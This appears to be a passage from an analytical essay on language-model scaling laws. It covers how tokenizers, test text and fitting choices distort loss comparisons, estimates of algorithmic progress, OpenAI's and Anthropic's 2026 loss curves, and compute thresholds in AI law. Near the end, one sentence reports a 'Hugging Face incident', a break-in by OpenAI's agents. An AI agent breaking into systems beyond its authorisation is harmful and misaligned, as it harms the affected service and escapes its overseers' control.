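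Errors of this size are common. Reversing WikiText's formatting changed GPT-2's loss by roughly 4%, and the choice of window changed it by up to 19% in the earlier example. These errors matter most for the best models, because the gap in the denominator shrinks as models improve. At a loss of 2.50, a 1% error corresponds to a factor of only about 1.2 in compute.

**Rescaling the loss and E together does no harm.** If tokens become 10% longer, both gaps grow by 10% and their ratio stays the same. The error comes from subtracting an E measured with one tokenizer from a loss measured with another. With the longer tokens, the model in the example has a loss of 2.09. Subtracting the new floor of 1.86 gives the correct gap of 0.23, while subtracting the old floor of 1.69 gives 0.40, as in the 10% row of the table. A reader who takes E from the Chinchilla paper and a loss from another laboratory's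 chart makes this mistake unless the tokenizers and test texts match.

A forecast can be uncertain even when the losses are measured perfectly. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, ran the standard fitting procedure on four published sets of training runs, then searched for other constants that fitted at least as well. They extended all the curves to 300 times the largest training compute. For a given target loss, the compute needed differed between the most extreme curves by a factor of 14 in the best case and 146 in the worst.

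Part of that spread comes from poor fitting. The standard procedure's errors were 2% to 180% above the minimum, and a looser fit leaves more room for alternatives. But on artificial data, two curves both within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of 75. These are extreme cases, not confidence intervals, and 300 times is a long extrapolation. Still, a reader who sees only one fitted curve can't tell from it that the alternatives exist.

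### Estimating algorithmic progress from pooled perplexities

Researchers can also use scaling laws to measure how much training methods have improved. If a 2023 model reaches a given loss with a tenth of the compute that a 2020 model needed, methods have become ten times as efficient. A model's effective compute is its actual training compute multiplied by this efficiency gain.

The most influential estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected published perplexities on WikiText-103, WikiText-2 and the Penn Treebank from about 200 papers, and tested 25 models themselves. About 230 models from 2012 to 2023 came with enough information to use. They modified the Chinchilla law so that each parameter and each training token counts for more every year:

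effective N = N × e^(g × years)

Effective D grows in the same way at its own rate. Since compute is proportional to N × D, the two growth rates add. For example, if effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, effective compute would double every 8 months.

They estimated that effective compute doubled every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. They could not estimate separate rates for parameters and data with any confidence, because a higher value for one could offset a lower value for the other. A naive extrapolation suggests that better methods between 2014 and 2023 improved performance as much as using about 22,000 times as much compute would have, though they caution that they never observed a gain that large.

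This analysis pools results that are hard to compare, for the reasons given in earlier sections. The main protection against this problem is that A and B take separate values for each benchmark. Typical vocabularies have about 10,000 entries for the Penn Treebank, 22,000 for WikiText-2 and 268,000 for WikiText-103, and the separate constants absorb most of that difference. Adding a term proportional to the logarithm of the vocabulary size changed the doubling time only slightly, to 8.0 months (4.0 to 17.1).

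This check is reassuring but weak. Most models tested on a given benchmark have similar vocabularies, as Ho and colleagues point out, so there is little variation for the extra term to capture. Vocabulary size is also only a rough stand-in for how much text each token covers. In the earlier WikiText-103 example, one model scored 2.80 nats per token and 2.98 nats per word. Ho and colleagues equate a year of progress with about a 10% fall in perplexity, or 0.105 nats, so confusing those two figures would produce an error equivalent to 1.7 years of progress.

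They list several other inconsistencies, with rough sizes. The last column converts these into years of progress:

| Difference between evaluations | Change in perplexity | Equivalent in years |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-word vocabulary in an older network | −30% | 3.4 |
| Adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to the training data | −32% | 3.7 |
| Reversing WikiText's formatting | −10% | 1.0 |
| Longer steps between test windows | +10% | 0.9 |

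Ho and colleagues reasonably reply that evaluation habits can't plausibly improve enough every year to produce a steady 10% fall. A one-time drop of 30% is 0.36 nats, compared with about 1.16 nats of progress over 11 years. If every late model had this advantage and no early model did, it would account for roughly 30% of the trend. The doubling time would be longer, but probably still within the published interval. Growing context length may matter more. Ho and colleagues roughly estimate that it lowered loss each year by 10% to 60% as much as algorithmic progress did. Whether to subtract this effect depends on whether the ability to use more text counts as progress.

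The estimate is now widely repeated. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study for efficiency growing by a factor of roughly 2 to 6 a year, which is about what the interval from Ho and colleagues implies.

Gundlach and colleagues tested the estimate by training models themselves. They compared LSTMs, an older type of network, with Transformers, the type behind most current language models, and removed recent improvements one at a time. Because they trained and tested the models in the same setup, their comparison avoids the problem of pooled perplexities.

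Most improvements cut compute by less than half, but the benefit of switching from LSTMs to Transformers grew with scale. Transformers needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy loss target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to 2023 compute budgets gives a factor of 352 for that switch. A better balance of parameters and data contributed a factor of 3.7, and improvements that work equally well at every scale contributed 2.6. Together these give a factor of about 3,360, compared with the 22,000 estimated by Ho and colleagues.

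The annual rates, 2.1 and 2.8 times a year, differ less than those totals suggest. The extrapolation is also very long, from models with at most 29 million parameters to budgets of about 10²² FLOP, and its result is sensitive to the difference between the two exponents. The fits subtract an assumed irreducible loss of 1.9, so an error in that value would affect the exponents. Gundlach and colleagues left out better tokenizers (perhaps a factor of 1.7) and better data (up to a factor of 3) because they considered the published estimates too uncertain.

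They also make a more damaging point, that there may be no single rate of progress. In a hypothetical series of Transformers, each model has the same efficiency trick and more compute than the last. The models' efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of ordinary Transformers. A forecast that multiplies future compute by a historical rate of progress should therefore state which older method the rate was measured against.

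Other recent work also makes the 8-month figure less certain. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument by Whitfill that newer models tend to have both better methods and more compute, and that correcting for this could cut the estimated progress by about a factor of ten. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared the gains from replacing GPT-2's design with OLMo 2's to the gains from replacing 2019 training data with 2025 data. On a naive reading, which they later qualify, better data engineering explains most of the gains. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that relaxing some common assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten.

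Similar estimates of algorithmic progress can measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post, discusses three sources that imply halving times of 8, 6 and 7.5 months, but argues that two concern training and one concerns the cost of running a model. Using benchmark scores instead of loss avoids the tokenizer problem, but the estimates are still noisy. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for newer models that matched older ones with less compute, and found that the compute needed fell by a factor of 2 to 400 per year, with a median of about 10. The paper calls this method quite unreliable.

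### The Direct Approach

In 2023, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu used the Chinchilla law for something more ambitious, a forecast of when AI would transform the economy. They called the method the Direct Approach. Barnett explains the idea in *A proposed method for forecasting AI*. If an expert can't tell a model's scientific papers from those of human researchers, the model must be competent at writing them, because any flaw would give it away. A model could be competent and still easy to recognize, so the method gives an upper bound on the compute needed. It works like this:

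1. Treat E as the entropy of human text. The gap L − E is then the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones.
2. Imagine an ideal judge who reads a text one token at a time and updates the odds that a model wrote it. On average, each token provides about L − E nats of evidence.
3. Calculate how many tokens the judge needs. Reaching 90% confidence from even odds takes 1.76 nats on average, so the number is about 1.76/(L − E).
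4. Multiply by a slowdown factor, because human judges are worse than the ideal one.
5. Find the loss at which this number equals the length of the task, then use the scaling law to convert that loss into compute.

With the 2022 constants, Chinchilla's gap is 0.23 nats, so an ideal judge would need about 8 tokens to distinguish its text from human text. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* uses a median slowdown of 53 for human judges, so a human would need about 410 tokens. The interactive model's default task length has an 80% range of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, with a logarithmic midpoint of about 21,000. Reaching that midpoint would require a gap of 0.0044 nats. The compute needed is about 6 × 10³⁴ FLOP with the 2022 constants and 3 × 10³² FLOP with the 2024 refit, about 200 times less.

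Epoch AI then lowers the requirement, because it is an upper bound, and combines it with projections of spending, hardware and algorithmic progress. This gives a median date of 2029, with an 80% range of 2025 to 2084. Epoch AI says this result isn't its overall view of the question.

The answer doesn't have to depend on how text is split into tokens. If tokens are 10% longer, each one provides 10% more evidence, but the same paper contains 9% fewer of them. The judge therefore needs the same amount of text, and the target is the same when measured in words.

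The model specifies the task in tokens, so its compute estimate depends on the tokenizer. If someone refits the law with the longer tokens but keeps the target at 21,000 tokens, the target covers 10% more text. The gap per byte then has to be smaller, and the compute requirement rises by about 70%. Switching between the two *SuperBPE* tokenizers, from an average of 4.46 bytes per token to 6.09, raises the requirement by a factor of about 5.5.

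Epoch AI's own conversion shows how easily this can go wrong. It takes 8.4 pages of 500 words, or 4,200 words, as the length of an average scientific paper, and assumes "0.75 tokens/word" to get 5,600 tokens. The arithmetic works only at 0.75 *words* per *token*. Someone who applied the printed ratio would get 3,150 tokens, and a compute requirement about 40 times lower. (The page also gives A as 306, where the 2022 fit has 406.)

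These errors are small compared with the method's other uncertainties. Because of the exponent, the default range of task lengths alone covers about 13 orders of magnitude in compute. The middle 70% of the range for the slowdown factor covers another nine, and those values come from an internal poll.

Relying on E is a deeper problem. One commenter on Barnett's post objected that E is only the loss that one architecture, trained in one way, would approach on one set of data. Barnett agreed, and replied that E should match the entropy of text if the range of possible models is broad enough, though limits such as context length probably prevent this for DeepMind's models. The uncertainty in E supports the commenter's objection. Besiroglu and colleagues give E a standard error of 0.03, about seven times the target gap of 0.0044, so no measured loss could show that a model had reached the target.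 Barnett himself thought the method would most likely turn out to be useless for forecasting.

### Forecasting task scores and other losses

One way around these problems is to leave loss out of the forecast. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, predict accuracy directly from training compute:

−ln Q = A / C^α

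Q is accuracy corrected for guessing. On a test with four options, a raw score of 62.5% is halfway between chance and a perfect score, so Q is 0.5 and −ln Q is 0.69. If α were 0.2 (a made-up value), ten times the compute would lower −ln Q to 0.44 and raise Q to 0.65. The formula has no irreducible term because the best possible accuracy is taken to be 100%.

The researchers trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and fitted the law to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. They then predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Across 12 benchmarks, the average error was 2.0 percentage points. The largest was 5.6 points, on a test of school mathematics.

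The usual way to forecast accuracy is to predict a loss from compute, often the loss on the correct answers, and then predict accuracy from that loss. Meta used a version of this method for Llama 3. Krajewski and colleagues found that predicting accuracy directly from compute extrapolates better, and they argue that errors compound over the two stages. The two-stage method also depends on the unit of loss, because a curve that links loss per token to accuracy for one tokenizer will be wrong for another.

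Accuracy has the advantage that, unlike loss, it is not measured per token, but the constants in a scaling law for accuracy still apply to only one training recipe. Krajewski and colleagues kept the tokenizer fixed and, in the simplest version of their law, trained every model on 20 tokens per parameter. In *SuperBPE*, a new tokenizer raised the average task score by four points at equal compute, so a laboratory that changes its tokenizer would have to fit the law again.

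The method also needs models that can already do the task a little. The researchers left out scores less than five points above chance because they were too noisy. Their extrapolation of 6.7 times is also short compared with the 300 times in Mlodozeniec and Frei's test, which included training runs by Krajewski and colleagues.

Another option is to predict one loss from another. Krajewski and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Brandfonbrener and colleagues that a model's losses on different datasets are predictable from each other. The scaling law suggests why. If the losses on two texts both follow power laws in compute, compute cancels out:

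L₂ − E₂ = K × (L₁ − E₁)^κ

A laboratory could use this relationship to estimate its loss on a new test text without knowing anyone's training compute. However, K still depends on the tokenizer, and both floors are extrapolations. The units are not a problem within one family of models, but applying the relationship to another laboratory's models requires both losses to be in bits per byte. The new models must also follow the same curve, which can be checked only by scoring some of them on both texts.

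## Comparing laboratories by their published loss

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a curve of their models' losses. Readers can't use these curves to tell which laboratory is ahead, because each laboratory scored its models on its own private code. They can still use each curve to see how fast that laboratory is improving, provided that its scoring method stayed the same.

### OpenAI's curve

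OpenAI has tracked pretraining loss privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). For models since GPT-3.5, OpenAI has measured loss on code from its own codebase that it kept out of training. Most of the approximate losses below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The loss for GPT-4o and o1, an early reasoning model, comes from The Rupture Brief, which takes it from Kaplan's reply to OpenAI.

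| Model | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 |
| GPT-4o and o1 | 0.904 | 2.47 |
| Model that began to produce major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 |

The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 means the later model gives the actual next token about 16% more probability, on geometric average. Most of this improvement came in 2026. Mowshowitz points out that pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, then dropped sharply between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. The main exception is GPT-4.5, a larger model that scored about as well as the much later GPT-5.5.

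The chart shows log-perplexity, which Raschka takes to be the usual loss with natural logarithms, so the unit is probably nats per token. The size of the numbers supports this. If they were in bits per byte, GPT-3.5's 0.99 would be far worse than the 0.600 that Maliyawala and Lisal's token model, with only about 350 million parameters, scored on code. OpenAI's private code may be harder to predict than the code in that test, but probably not by enough to explain the gap.

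It is less clear which tokenizer OpenAI used to count tokens. It could have divided each model's total loss by the number of tokens from that model's own tokenizer, or it could have used one token count for all the models, in which case a change of tokenizer wouldn't distort the comparison. The essay seems to leave this open, since Mowshowitz discusses it at length but can't settle the concern about the switch from GPT-4's tokenizer (cl100k) to GPT-4o's (o200k). He also says that OpenAI admits its held-out test set is small, but doesn't give its size.

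Converting the losses to bits per byte would require the average length of a token on the test code. Averages of 3 and 4 bytes are both plausible for code, and they give quite different results:

| Loss (nats per token) | Bits per byte with 3-byte tokens | Bits per byte with 4-byte tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| 0.91 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| 0.76 | 0.37 | 0.27 |

A model with GPT-3.5's loss and 4-byte tokens would predict the code slightly better than a model with a loss of 0.76 and 3-byte tokens, so this difference in token length is enough to cancel about four years of progress.

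Context length also affects the loss, and newer models accept much longer inputs than GPT-3.5 did. If OpenAI evaluated each model with its full context window, the newer ones would more often have had a function's definition in context when predicting a call to it. In the earlier made-up example of a long document, increasing the window from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens lowered the loss by about 4%. The effect could be larger for files from a single codebase, because they constantly refer to each other.

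### Testing the tokenizer objection

Suppose that OpenAI did divide by each model's own tokens and made no correction. To compare GPT-4o with GPT-4, you would then have to restate GPT-4o's loss in the older tokens:

loss per cl100k token = 0.904 × (number of o200k tokens / number of cl100k tokens)

Here is what that gives for different token counts on the test code:

| o200k tokens, compared with cl100k | GPT-4o's loss per cl100k token | Change from GPT-4's 0.91 |
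|---|---|---|
| 5% fewer | 0.859 | −5.6% |
| 1% fewer | 0.895 | −1.7% |
| Same number | 0.904 | −0.7% |
| 1% more | 0.913 | +0.3% |
| 5% more | 0.949 | +4.3% |

A 1% change in the number of tokens shifts the loss by 0.009, which is more than the 0.006 gap between the two models. If o200k splits the code into 0.7% more tokens, the gap disappears. GPT-4's loss of about 0.91 is also rounded. It could be anything from 0.905 to 0.915, so the gap could be as small as 0.001 or as large as 0.011. The published figures therefore can't show whether GPT-4o's base model was better than GPT-4's at predicting this code.

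Both tokenizers are public, so anyone can count the tokens they produce on open-source code, but only OpenAI can count them on the code it used for the test. The o200k vocabulary is about twice as large as that of cl100k, so it probably produces fewer tokens. Code may be an exception because it is full of spaces and digits, which made GPT-4's tokenizer produce more tokens than GPT-3's in Sanders's arithmetic example. If o200k produces fewer tokens on OpenAI's code, an uncorrected curve makes GPT-4o look worse than it is, and the flat part of the curve hides some progress.

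The fall in 2026, however, could come from a change of tokenizer alone. A model no better than GPT-4o would show a loss of 0.76 if its tokenizer split the code into 19% more tokens. When Limisiewicz and colleagues disabled 90% of their tokenizer's merges, the average token shrank from 4.57 to 3.71 bytes, so the same text took 23% more tokens. A switch like that would turn a loss of 0.904 into 0.73 without any improvement in prediction. A laboratory might have a reason to make it, since the tokenizer with shorter tokens did slightly better at the largest compute budget tested in that study.

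A single tokenizer change shifts the loss only once, so it can't explain every step of the improvement Mowshowitz describes, which starts with GPT-5.3 and continues through GPT-6.2 to an unreleased internal model. OpenAI's own researchers would also probably notice if the loss per token fell by a sixth while the code length stayed the same. The tokenizer objection is therefore weak for the overall fall in 2026, though it is strong for small gaps between neighbouring models.

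### The bend in 2026

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted OpenAI's losses, excluding its internal model, with two straight lines that meet at a break point. The loss falls by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. In a later update, METR describes the decline since early 2026 as roughly four to ten times faster than before, depending on the fit, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report.

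The range is wide partly because the ratio's denominator is small. With a later slope of 0.156, an earlier slope of 0.039 gives a ratio of 4, and one of 0.016 gives a ratio of 10. The earlier slope depends heavily on a few models. GPT-4's loss was 0.08 lower than GPT-3.5's, but in the 14 months from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, the loss fell by only about 0.005 a year. Starting the fit with GPT-4 instead of GPT-3.5 could therefore change the ratio considerably.

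The tokenizer could affect the ratio too. Suppose o200k produces 2% fewer tokens on the test code and every model from GPT-4o onwards uses it. Correcting for this would lower those models' losses by about 0.018. That would add roughly 0.006 a year to the earlier decline over three years and reduce the ratio from 7.1 to about 5.5, so the bend would be less sharp but still present.

Forecasts depend heavily on how one interprets the bend. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities once losses reach 0.68 to 0.70. Getting there from 0.76 would take five or six months at the faster rate and about three years at the slower one.

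The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it is possible, given how little held-out data there is.

A small test set by itself is unlikely to produce a fall of 0.14 nats. Suppose the set has 200 files and the difference between two models' losses varies from file to file with a standard deviation of 0.06 nats. The average difference has a standard error of 0.06/√200, or about 0.004. The gap of 0.006 between GPT-4 and GPT-4o could easily be chance, but a fall of 0.14 would be more than 30 times the standard error. With only 20 files, it would still be about ten times the standard error. For memorization to explain the fall, the later model would need to have memorized about 16% of the test set, measured in bits.

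A bias that affects all the files is harder to rule out. Ivanov links to a critique by Ord that loss on code is confounded because developers have focused more on code when training recent models. A model could then improve quickly on OpenAI's test without improving as much on other text. Ivanov measured open models' losses on web text, code and a miscellaneous mix, found that the three correlated strongly, and concluded that the choice of code doesn't matter much.

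This is reassuring about code in general, but not necessarily about OpenAI's code. If OpenAI trains its newer models on the rest of its codebase, they will learn its internal libraries and naming habits, even if the test files are excluded. Open models from other developers don't have this advantage, so Ivanov's comparison can't detect it. OpenAI could check by scoring the same 13 models on public code and on prose written after their training cutoffs.

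The dates on the chart could also distort the slope. According to Raschka's caption, OpenAI plots its models by release or evaluation date. If a laboratory trains two models 12 months apart, but releases the first after eight months and the second after two, they appear six months apart on the chart. The loss then seems to fall twice as fast as it did. Shorter delays before release could therefore explain part of the steeper decline, but only a large change in delays could explain a factor of seven.

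### Catching up on pretraining

The bend may also be real but temporary. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then fixed the problem. The evidence is mostly circumstantial:

- The bend lines up with a model known as Spud, from around March 2026. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman described it as two years of research progress coming to fruition at once.
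- gw estimates that five to six months separate Spud from GPT-6.2. Outside estimates put the length of a laboratory's largest training runs at three to four months, so there was enough time for at least one further run.
- OpenAI may have had spare computing capacity that it couldn't use well until its pretraining methods worked. It could then have scaled up quickly, perhaps in several overlapping steps.

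gw doesn't claim that this is definitely right, but regards it as the default explanation that others have to beat, and criticizes METR's report for leaving it out.

If gw is right, neither fitted slope is a good guide to the future, because the earlier one reflects a period when pretraining had stalled and the later one includes the gains from catching up. The loss fell from 0.91 in March 2023 to about 0.76 in late 2026, an average of roughly 0.04 a year. At that rate, reaching 0.68 to 0.70 would take about one and a half to two more years. Pachocki is more optimistic and, according to overfeed.news, thinks another wave of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027.

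Raschka would like to see the same plot with training compute instead of dates on the horizontal axis, which would help test gw's explanation. If the models of 2026 lie on the same smooth curve as the older ones, more compute is enough to explain their lower losses. If they lie well below it, OpenAI's methods or data must have improved too. gw's account allows for both, but the difference matters because spare compute eventually runs out.

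### The missing bend in capability indices

Two broader measures of capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on many benchmarks, and METR's own index, the MCI, show no bend at the corresponding time. Techkoll reports that Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR suggested an explanation in a research note on 5 December. In their account, a model's results depend on its base model and on how well it uses the many tokens it can write while working on a task. Using those tokens better can raise benchmark scores even when the loss barely changes, and the balance between the two factors has changed over time in OpenAI's models.

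The note presents a hypothesis. METR describes such notes as unfinished and less thoroughly reviewed than its research reports, and says they don't necessarily represent the whole organisation's view.

The hypothesis also seems to require a coincidence. Suppose that an index rises by 16 points a year both before and after the bend, and that falling loss contributed two of those points before it. If the loss then falls seven times as fast and each drop of a given size adds as many points as before, it contributes 14 points a year. The contribution from better use of output tokens must then have fallen from 14 points a year to two, just as pretraining progress sped up. This could happen if OpenAI moved people and compute from improving the use of output tokens to pretraining. Alternatively, a given drop in loss may add fewer index points than it used to.

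You would also expect an index without a bend if the bend in the loss came from the measurement, or if the models improved mainly on OpenAI's own code. The indices therefore give Ord's worry some support, but not much, because a benchmark index can easily miss a change that has lasted less than a year. Researchers could test METR's hypothesis more directly by giving all the models the same limited number of output tokens. If the hypothesis is right, scores under that limit should follow the base models' losses more closely and show more of a bend.

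### Anthropic's curve

Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December, in a separate chart from OpenAI's. According to The Rupture Brief, he notes that the two scales aren't comparable because each laboratory measures loss on its own codebase. Dividing each loss by the number of bytes wouldn't fix this, since the laboratories would still be using different text. In the earlier example of a program file, replacing spaces with tabs raised the score from 0.49 to 0.55 bits per byte. Two companies' code can also contain different proportions of comments, tests, configuration files and machine-generated boilerplate.

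Even the percentage by which each curve fell is hard to compare, because it depends on the irreducible loss. Suppose one model is 0.30 nats above the irreducible loss on two sets of code, and a better model halves this gap on both. If the irreducible loss is 0.60 on the first set, the total loss falls from 0.90 to 0.75, or 17%. If it is 0.30 on the second, the total falls from 0.60 to 0.45, or 25%. The percentage drop is 1.5 times as large on the second set, although the gap shrank by the same amount on both.

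The shape of a curve is more robust. Suppose that for any given model the losses on the two codebases are related by a straight line:

loss on Anthropic's code ≈ a + b × loss on OpenAI's code

Switching from one codebase to the other then multiplies every slope by b. With b = 0.7, OpenAI's two slopes would become 0.015 and 0.109 a year, but the second would still be 7.1 times the first, and the break would still be in February 2026. The date of a break and the ratio of the slopes on either side of it can therefore be compared between laboratories, at least roughly. The scaling-law relationship between losses on two texts is generally a curve, but a straight line is a reasonable approximation over a short range. The comparison also requires each laboratory to have kept its tokenizer, test text and scoring method fixed, or to have corrected for any changes.

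According to METR's update, as reported by Techkoll, Anthropic's loss also appears to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. Part of the reason may be that OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept declining. This fits gw's explanation quite well. If the bend came only from a new method that spread through the whole industry, both curves should bend about equally, so the sharper bend at OpenAI, which had stalled, suggests that some of its rapid progress was catching up. But two curves are little evidence, and the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one is unstable when the earlier slope is small.

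None of this shows which laboratory has the better base model. A few days before Anthropic published its curve, Mowshowitz wrote that it would be fine at first if different laboratories' numbers weren't comparable, because the change in loss within one family of models matters most. He also wants other laboratories, including Google, to publish their losses, ideally in a comparable form.

### Equal loss, unequal capability

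Even if losses were comparable, they would not reflect what happens after pretraining. In Kaplan's figures, as The Rupture Brief reports them, GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss near 0.904, but their capability scores are 127 and 142.5. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds o3, a later reasoning model with roughly the same loss as GPT-4o and a score of 149. These scores are probably on the ECI scale, because Kaplan's section heading refers to the ECI, although The Rupture Brief calls the scale Anthropic's internal capability index.

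Epoch AI estimates that the best models' scores rise by 16.6 ECI points a year. The 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 therefore equals about 16 months of progress at the frontier, with almost no change in pretraining loss. Kaplan attributes such gains to large-scale reinforcement learning.

The losses describe base models, so they would have to be about equal if o1 and o3 started from GPT-4o's base model or one much like it. Letting the finished model think for longer doesn't change the figure either. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI says that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, doesn't reduce its perplexity. These examples therefore show that a base model's loss can be a poor guide to the capability of the finished system, which matters for the loss limits that Pachocki has proposed. They don't show that pretraining loss is a noisy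 measure of the base model.

GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 may be another case of equal loss and unequal capability, but the evidence is less clear. Their losses are similar, and GPT-5.5 benefited from later post-training. However, if OpenAI changed tokenizers between them without correcting for it, their losses per byte could differ by several percent. The examples with GPT-4o are safer because models built on the same base model share a tokenizer.

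### Many models on one scale

Researchers can avoid the problem of private test sets by scoring open models themselves. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this for about 30 public models from different organisations, comparing each model's bits per character with its average score on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, programming and mathematics. Models that encoded text in fewer bits almost always scored higher on the benchmarks, and the relationship was nearly linear, with a correlation of around −0.95.

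That study predates reasoning models, and post-training has changed a lot since then. Ivanov's analysis from 30 November 2026 covers the newer period. He took every reasoning model that had an ECI score and an available base model, apart from DeepSeek V4 Pro, which didn't fit on his machine. The 19 models range from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. For each one, he calculated a loss for the base model, normalized to be independent of the tokenizer, and fitted a linear formula:

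ECI score = a + b × base model's loss + c × release date

The coefficient c is the number of points that models gain each year at a fixed loss. Its estimate is the 6.9 mentioned earlier, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. He also applied Epoch AI's method for measuring the frontier to open reasoning models alone, which gave a trend of 13.3 points a year. His main result is the ratio of the two rates, 52% (interval 35% to 75%).

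Choosing between bits per byte and nats per character changes b but not c or the quality of the fit, so the choice doesn't matter here. Dividing each loss by the model's own token count would be a problem, because each tokenizer would multiply the loss by a different number. If newer models tended to have longer or shorter tokens, some of that error would end up in c.

Ivanov used three mixes of text, each made up of three datasets, all dating from after the models' knowledge cutoffs. The test text therefore can't simply have been copied into the training data. The choice may also put the older models at a slight disadvantage, because more time passed between their cutoffs and the test text. Their losses would then look a little too high for their capability, and Ivanov's 6.9 points a year would be a little too low. The size of this effect is unclear, but the models' release dates span only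 18 months.

Ivanov's formula, which uses both loss and release date, explains 90% of the variation in ECI scores. Huang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.95 between loss and benchmark scores, which means that loss alone explained about as much of the variation in their data (0.95² is 0.90). The samples and benchmarks are too different for a precise comparison, but the contrast fits the view that post-training has become a more important source of capability and that loss alone now captures less of it.

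Nineteen models are too few to separate the effects of loss and date well, especially as several come from the same developers. Ivanov reports that simple changes to the method made little difference. More aggressive changes, such as using models from only one laboratory, could move the estimate further, though the error bars always included 52%. The choice of text had little effect as long as he averaged over a mix. Losses on individual datasets didn't always agree as closely, which is a reason for caution about a curve based on a single company's code.

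Closed models may gain more than this at a fixed loss. OpenAI's score rose by 22 points from GPT-4o in May 2024 to o3 in April 2025 with little change in loss, more than three times Ivanov's rate. Most of that rise came from the switch to reasoning, which his sample doesn't capture because all 19 models already reason. From o1 to o3, both reasoning models, the score rose by 6.5 points in less than half a year, still faster than his estimate. But three models that commentators picked to illustrate the problem can't establish a trend.

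## Compute thresholds and loss limits in safety policy

Tokenization matters little for a legal threshold on training compute, because the tokenizer changes only the number of tokens a model processes. It matters more for triggers based on effective compute, which developers can calculate by comparing losses, and most for a loss limit, because the loss directly determines whether a developer may continue.

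### Thresholds on training compute

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its total training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce the model's systemic risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ FLOP, as 机器之心 notes. Under SB 53, the total includes compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

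Take a model with 100 billion parameters and 16 trillion training tokens. By the usual rule, it needs 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.6 × 10¹³ = 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the EU threshold. Suppose its tokens average 4.46 bytes, like those of the ordinary tokenizer in *SuperBPE*. With other tokenizers, the same text and the same number of active parameters would give:

| Tokenizer | Tokens (trillions) | Training compute (10²⁴ FLOP) |
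|---|---|---|
| Superword (6.09 bytes per token) | 11.7 | 7.0 |
| Ordinary | 16.0 | 9.6 |
| 4.2% more tokens | 16.7 | 10.0 |
| 10% more tokens | 17.6 | 10.6 |
| One token per byte | 71.4 | 42.8 |

A tokenizer that uses 10% more tokens therefore takes the model past 10²⁵ operations. The model performs the extra operations, so this isn't a measurement error. But two developers who train equally large models on the same text with different tokenizers can fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

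The developer at 10.6 × 10²⁴ could get back below the threshold by leaving out 6% of the training text. According to the refitted Chinchilla law, that would raise the loss by less than 0.001 nats per token. If training methods become 2.8 times as efficient each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, they also make up for a 10% difference in compute in about five weeks.

A much bigger problem is that strong models can stay below the thresholds. McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that had advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. The figure covers both pretraining and reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply there that the largest Claude models could have used more, since McCandlish said only "most".

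McCandlish thinks a training compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs alone would miss some capable models. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he says relying on it left the Hugging Face incident, a break-in by OpenAI's agents, outside regulation. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs for large developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

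If progress in methods continues at 2.8 times a year, lowering a threshold tenfold makes up for only a little over two years of it. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan thinks a developer could eventually stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in any single training run. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because laboratories need so much of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A threshold on single runs doesn't limit how many experiments a laboratory performs between them.

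### Triggers based on effective compute

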